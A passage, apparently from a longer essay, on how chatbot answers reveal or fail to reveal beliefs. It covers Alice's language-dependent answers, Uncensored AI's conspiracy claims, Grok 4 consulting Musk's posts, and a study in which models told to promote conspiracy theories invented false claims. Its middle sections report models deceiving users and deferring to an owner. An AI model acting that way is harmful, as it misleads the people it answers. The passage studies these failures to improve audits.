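Who controls Crimea and what happened in a battle don't depend on the language of the question, so if an assistant's account of such facts changes with the language, at least one version isn't tracking them. Euronews (2026) reported research by the Policy Genome project in which the language of a question affected how likely chatbots were to give disinformation about the war in Ukraine.

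Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, is an extreme case. *Uncensored AI* (Thomas and Schumann, 2026) reports that it refused to answer questions in English, usually refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian, and mostly spread disinformation in Russian. In *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, Mehmeti (2026) describes how a research team in Kosovo asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Alice 100 questions about disputed history and territory. Most of the answers were broadly accurate. In a second test, the team asked three sensitive questions from each of six Balkan countries, and the answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed little.

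Thomas and Schumann focus mainly on Uncensored AI, a chatbot that its makers sell as a source of unfiltered information. NewsGuard found that the chatbot endorsed claims that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged and that Israeli agents killed the activist Charlie Kirk. In Euronews's own tests, it called the "Great Replacement" of Europe's population a documented policy and denied the Holocaust. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers shared its answers as support for such theories.

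This system is independent of the consensus, with a very high $f$ in the earlier formula. It sometimes gave thoughtful answers to the same questions, so it doesn't seem to hold the conspiracy theories as stable beliefs. A prompt or further training that favours a defiant style could produce this behaviour without changing what the underlying model represents as true, though nobody has published a test of that.

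In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, several users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contested subjects. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it treated Musk's views as relevant when someone asked for its own. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, gave a very different result. xAI later offered a similar explanation and changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis.

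Which side to support in the conflict is partly a question of values, so Grok's answer isn't a clear factual error. But Grok had instructions not to defer to the mainstream, and it deferred to its owner, Musk. That is a problem for a system advertised as truth-seeking, because its answer might well have been different if Musk's opinion had been different, even with no change in the conflict itself.

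### Arguing for either side

Models will often argue for a claim just because someone tells them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had each person discuss it with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

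GPT-4o with its usual safeguards followed both instructions in nearly every conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' belief rose by an average of 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Removing the safeguards made little difference. When GPT-4o corrected its false claims in a later conversation, belief fell by more than it had risen.

In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations it didn't promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it argued against theories, it was about as persuasive as before.

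The drop in false claims is better evidence of what GPT-4o knew than the original falsehoods are, because the model could only follow the new instruction if it could already tell, at least roughly, which of its arguments were false. Its earlier fabrications about chemtrails were therefore poor evidence that it believed in them. The remaining effect also shows the limits of checking claims one at a time, because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

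In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows how the models responded when told to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
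| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, despite its instructions. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive, which again suggests that a model can make a misleading case without many false claims.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is valuable in an assistant, but it isn't necessarily truth-seeking. A model could behave in much the same way by recalling published rebuttals, which exist for most well-known conspiracy theories, or by opposing anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. A useful control would be to ask GPT-5.2 to argue that real conspiracies, such as the Watergate cover-up, never happened, and see whether it resisted that instruction too.

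### From an answer to a belief

Under the working definition, a model believes a claim only if it asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. Audits usually record only whether the model asserts the claim. In Costello and colleagues' study, the same model asserted opposite things to different people on the same day, so assertion alone can be weak evidence of belief.

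Le Chat's answer about typhus on the aircraft carrier could have several explanations. The model might have learned the story in training, though this is unlikely because the story was only weeks old. It might have found the story through a web search and repeated it without assessing it. Or it might have accepted the question's premise that the outbreak had happened. In the last two cases, the model may retain nothing about the outbreak after the conversation ends.

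Auditors could separate these explanations with little extra work. They could ask the question again with web search turned off, in neutral wording, or with the same article attributed to a different site. They could also ask a question that doesn't mention the outbreak but whose answer depends on it, such as whether the ship was ready to sail that week, and then challenge the answer. Auditors would learn more about a model's beliefs by testing 50 claims this way than by asking a single question about each of 500.

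Correct answers also need to be checked for their cause, because an assistant that debunks a claim may just have recalled a correction, found a fact-check online or followed a rule about sensitive subjects. NewsGuard draws its test claims from a database that lists each falsehood with its debunking, so its audits test only errors that someone has already caught.

Logs of searches and written reasoning sometimes show how a model reached an answer. Grok's search tool displayed its queries, which is how observers learned that it was consulting Musk's posts. If the model had instead learned Musk's opinions in training, it could have given the same one-word answer, and the log would not have shown why.
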